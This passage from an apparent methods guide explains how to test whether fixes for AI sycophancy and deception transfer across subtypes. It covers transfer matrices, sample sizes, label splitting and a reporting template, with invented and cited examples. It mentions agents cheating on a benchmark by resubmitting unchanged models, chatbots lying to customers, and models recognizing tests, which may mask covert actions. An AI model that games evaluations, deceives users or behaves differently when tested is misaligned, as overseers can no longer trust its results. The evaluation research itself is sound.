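Testing on a subtype left out of training can show where a mitigation fails. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trained an "honest persona" in two models to flag problems such as sycophancy, reward hacking and hidden goals, then tested it on kinds of misbehavior left out of its training. The persona detected most of them well but did very badly on fabricated statistics unless its training had included them. The paper's explanation is that a model may make up a statistic without representing it as false, whereas the other kinds involve knowingly acting against the user.

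### Reading a transfer matrix

A transfer matrix puts all the results in one table, with a row for each subtype the team trained on and a column for each subtype it tested. It shows what an intervention changed, whereas the multitrait-multimethod matrix correlates test scores. In this invented example, a team makes three versions of a chatbot and tests each on 1,000 new prompts per subtype. The cells give failure rates.

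| Trained on | Caving under pressure | Excessive praise | Withheld criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original chatbot) | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Caving under pressure | 10% | 39% | 41% |
| Excessive praise | 38% | 12% | 18% |
| Withheld criticism | 48% | 20% | 14% |

Different patterns support different sentences:

| Pattern | Sentence it supports |
|---|---|
| Only the trained subtype improves, as in the caving row | "Training against caving reduced caving. We found no clear effect on praise or criticism." |
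| Two subtypes improve whichever one the team trains on, as with praise and criticism | "Training against either excessive praise or withheld criticism reduced both." |
| An untrained subtype gets worse, as in the bottom row | "Training against withheld criticism reduced it and excessive praise, but made caving more common." |
| Every subtype improves in every row, which did not happen here | "Training against any one of the three forms of sycophancy we tested reduced all three." |

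None of the rows in the table supports the claim "our method reduces sycophancy". Even the last sentence in the table covers only the subtypes tested. A claim about sycophancy in general would need an argument from varied successes, like the one Cronbach and Meehl made about interest scores. A claim of "no clear effect" should also include a range. For example, the change in excessive praise from 40% to 39% is compatible with anything from a fall of about 5 percentage points to a rise of about 3.

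*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) contains a real matrix of this sort for probes in Llama 3.3 70B. Each probe had an AUC above 0.95 on its own kind of data, and probes trained on any of five kinds of truth worked well on the other four. Probes trained on sycophantic lies did not transfer to those five. Transfer between sycophancy and the other kinds was much better in models tested before the training that turns them into chatbots. A transfer matrix therefore describes a particular version of a model, and a developer who retrains the model may need to measure transfer again.

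### How many prompts each cell needs

Suppose a team tests 100 prompts from one subtype before applying its method and 100 after, and the failure rate falls from 20% to 15%. The standard error of the difference, which measures how much the result would typically vary with a new sample of prompts, is:

√(0.20 × 0.80/100 + 0.15 × 0.85/100) ≈ 0.054

The fall of 0.05 is less than one standard error, so chance could easily produce it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, the team needs this many prompts in each condition:

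*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.85) / 0.05² ≈ 900

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a more general version of this formula and suggests that new benchmarks contain at least 1,000 questions.

Miller also recommends testing both versions of a model on the same prompts and analyzing the difference prompt by prompt. Some prompts are hard for both versions, and this comparison removes much of that shared variation. If the before and after results have a correlation of 0.5, the team in the example needs about 450 prompts instead of 900.

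Near-duplicate prompts can make a result look more precise than it is. A team that writes 90 scenarios and rewords each one ten times has 900 prompts but may have little more information than 90 would give. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the standard error was about three times as large after accounting for this overlap as when every question was treated as independent. Reducing it to the smaller figure would take about nine times as many questions.

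Testing many subtypes also raises the risk of a false positive. If a method does nothing and a team tests it on ten subtypes, the chance that at least one result crosses the 5% threshold is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. With 100 prompts per condition and a true failure rate of 20% throughout, the best of the ten results would show a fall of almost 9 percentage points on average, so reporting only that subtype would make the method appear to work.

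A simple correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With ten subtypes, detecting the fall from 20% to 15% would then take about 1,500 prompts per condition. *evalci* (2026), which introduces software for comparing models, reanalyzed a public leaderboard and found that a third of the gaps between neighboring models were not statistically significant after a similar correction. Another option is to retest the best subtype on fresh prompts, so that a lucky first result doesn't count in its favor.

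Repeated attempts at one test cause the same problem. Chen and colleagues warn that their best scores are biased upward because each is the highest of roughly 150 scores. They also found that agents cheated with 39 of 1,601 methods. In 26 of the 39, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score from noise.

### When to split a label

Sycophancy is worth splitting into subtypes when they respond differently to an intervention or cause different harm. Being able to tell groups apart isn't a sufficient reason to report them separately, since a good classifier could probably distinguish groups divided by topic, tone, language or length of conversation. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues, 2026) points out that a distinct cluster in the data may be useless for making a decision, and that a group at high risk may respond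 to treatment like everyone else.

Trials of the asthma drug mepolizumab show how a treatment's effect can differ between types of a disease. Mepolizumab is an antibody that lowers the number of eosinophils, white blood cells that are unusually common in people with eosinophilic asthma. According to *Switching Biological Therapies in Severe Asthma*, early trials in people with mild to moderate asthma found no relevant change in symptoms or lung function. In later trials on severe eosinophilic asthma, the drug cut the rate of attacks by about half. Those patients also had more severe disease, so asthma type may not be the only reason the results differed. But *Efficacy of Anti-Interleukin-5 Therapy with Mepolizumab in Patients with Asthma*, a review of the trials, compared the types directly and found a greater reduction in attacks among patients with eosinophilic asthma.

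Doctors can also distinguish patients by their levels of IgE, an antibody involved in allergies. In one of the later trials, mepolizumab reduced attacks regardless of a patient's IgE level. Of the two measures, only the eosinophil count helps a doctor decide whether to prescribe this drug. The IgE level could matter more for a drug that blocks IgE.

The four groups in Pokharel and Agrawal's study of changed answers are a comparable case in AI. Using one fix for all four cut the sycophancy rate by 16 to 34 percentage points, depending on the model and dataset. Choosing the best fix for each group barely improved on that, so there was little reason to split the label when choosing between those fixes. It still makes sense to report the groups separately because they differ in harm. A chatbot that drops a correct answer misinforms its user, while one that drops a wrong answer may help.

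To show that two subtypes respond differently, a team has to compare the two effects directly. If one subtype shows a statistically significant fall in failures and another shows a nonsignificant fall, the difference between them may be only noise. Comparing the effects takes more data than testing either one alone, because both are uncertain. If a method lowers one subtype's failure rate from 20% to 15% and leaves another at 20%, detecting the difference takes about 1,900 prompts per condition in each subtype.

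### Objections to splitting

One objection to splitting umbrella labels is that the splitting never ends. Ye and colleagues list several existing schemes for sycophancy. One separates changed answers, biased feedback and mimicry of the user's errors, while another divides sycophancy into informational, cognitive and affective kinds. The categories in these schemes overlap without matching. If every new paper adds a scheme, no two results will be comparable.

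Requiring subtypes to differ in response or harm limits how finely a label is split. Two proposed subtypes can stay together until someone shows a difference large enough to change what a developer or user would do. Whether to separate them can also depend on the method, because one fix may affect praise and criticism equally while another affects only praise. Bi and colleagues describe a set of groups as a way of representing variation, not as proof that those types exist in nature. Researchers can therefore merge two subtypes for one purpose without deciding whether they are fundamentally the same.

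Another objection is that people need common words. A parent, journalist or legislator can discuss sycophantic chatbots without learning what "indirectness" means in ELEPHANT, and a shared word helps researchers find related work. Ye and colleagues accept this, so they keep the word "sycophancy" and add a vocabulary for its parts. They say that breadth is a problem only when it prevents people from comparing or combining findings. Doctors likewise still use "asthma". A paper can have "sycophancy" in its title if the sentence reporting the result names the behavior that changed.

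A harder objection to answer is that some subtypes are rare or expensive to test, so a report full of tiny samples could mislead readers more than one pooled figure. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the usual error bars are much too narrow for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. In an extreme case, a model that never fails in 20 prompts gets an error bar of zero width, even though a model that fails 14% of the time would have about a 5% chance of the same result. Bowyer and colleagues recommend other methods for small samples, including Bayesian ones.

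Statisticians often handle small groups with partial pooling, which pulls each group's estimate toward the average for all groups. The pull is stronger when a group has less data:

estimate = *w* × (group's own result) + (1 − *w*) × (average result)

*w* = *τ*² / (*τ*² + *s*²)

Here *s* is the standard error of the group's own result, and *τ* is how much the true effects typically vary between groups. Bi and colleagues recommend partial pooling because it stabilizes noisy estimates, but warn that too much pooling can hide real differences.

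Suppose a method lowers the failure rate by 10 percentage points on average, and its true effects vary between subtypes with a standard deviation of about 5 points. In a rare subtype with 40 prompts, failures rise from 8 to 10, an increase of 5 points with a standard error of about 9. Partial pooling, which pulls each subtype's estimate toward the average, gives an estimated fall of about 6.6 points. That may be the best guess if the rare subtype resembles the others, but it isn't evidence that the method transfers, because the calculation assumes the resemblance. The team should publish the raw counts next to the pooled estimate and say that it has too little data to judge the rare subtype.

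### Filling in a reporting template

Shi and colleagues offer a seven-item template for describing new deception benchmarks. Researchers can adapt it to mitigations by filling it in once for the training data and once for each test. Any item that differs between the training data and a test shows a kind of transfer that the study tested.

Here is an invented abstract: "Deception by AI systems erodes public trust. We present ClearTune, a fine-tuning method that reduces deception in language models by 70%."

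The team trained a chatbot on sales conversations in which it had a target to meet and a record of each product's faults. In 1,000 new conversations, it made false statements about products in 30% before training and 9% afterwards. The team also held out 200 conversations to test whether the chatbot would leave out a serious fault, which it did in 40% before training and 38% afterwards. The last column of the table covers both tests.

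| Item | Options in the template | ClearTune's tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Object | The outside world, or the model's own knowledge and confidence, reasoning, sources, abilities, promises or goals | The outside world (facts about products) |
| 2. Mechanism | Fabrication, omission or pragmatic distortion | Fabrication in the main test, omission in the held-out test |
| 3. Type | Behavioral, strategic or not distinguished | Not distinguished |
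| 4. Audience | Users, evaluators or the training process | Users |
| 5. Incentives | Whether the test varies the model's incentive to deceive | No, the chatbot always had a sales target |
| 6. Capability and honesty | Whether the test separates ignorance from deception about known information | Yes, the chatbot stated the facts correctly when asked neutrally |
| 7. Notes | Anything else | One model with 8 billion parameters |

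The inflated sentence can now become: "In one 8-billion-parameter model, ClearTune reduced false statements to customers from 30% to 9% of 1,000 new sales conversations in which the model had the correct facts. We found no clear change in misleading omissions (40% before and 38% after, in 200 conversations)."

The new version is longer but still fits in an abstract. It replaces "language models" with the one model tested and "deception" with false statements to customers. It gives both rates, so readers can see that the chatbot still misinforms customers in about one conversation in eleven. A careful reader can also work out from the sample size that the omission result is weak, since it is compatible with anything from a 12-point fall to an 8-point rise.

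For the incentives item, every conversation included a sales target, so the results don't show whether ClearTune works when the chatbot has a stronger reason to mislead, or whether the target had anything to do with the false statements. The team can't fix this by rewording the claim and would need another experiment that varies the target.

### What careful reporting cannot fix

A team can't hold out a subtype that nobody has named. Shi and colleagues based their categories on existing research and expect them to change. Chen and colleagues note that some failures have no benchmark because they are new, or because they seemed too minor in weaker models to be worth testing. They suggest training a model to predict which failures the next generation of AI systems will have, and building tools that turn a few examples of a new failure into a full test. Open-ended audits, in which one model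 invents situations to provoke another, may also find unexpected failures. But the auditor in their main experiments had instructions for each failure that named the mechanism to look for, which limits how far it would stray from that mechanism.

Flaws in scoring can also look like transfer. Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks scored by a language model tended to agree with one another even when they tested different concepts. Suppose one judge model scores every cell of a transfer matrix and gives lower sycophancy scores to replies with a formal tone. A fix that only made the chatbot more formal would lower the failure rate in every column, and the team could wrongly conclude that the fix transfers even if it reported every cell accurately. Having people grade a sample of replies from each subtype could expose this. A second judge with different instructions could too, unless it has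 the same bias as the first.

Training that makes a model better at recognizing tests can produce the same pattern. Better test recognition may explain part of the drop in covert actions that OpenAI and Apollo Research measured. Holding out subtypes doesn't help, because the model may recognize those tests too. In their experiments on larger models, Chen and colleagues rejected any method that made a model show more awareness of being tested. That check can catch an increase in visible awareness, but not a model that recognized the tests from the start or one that gives no sign of recognizing them.
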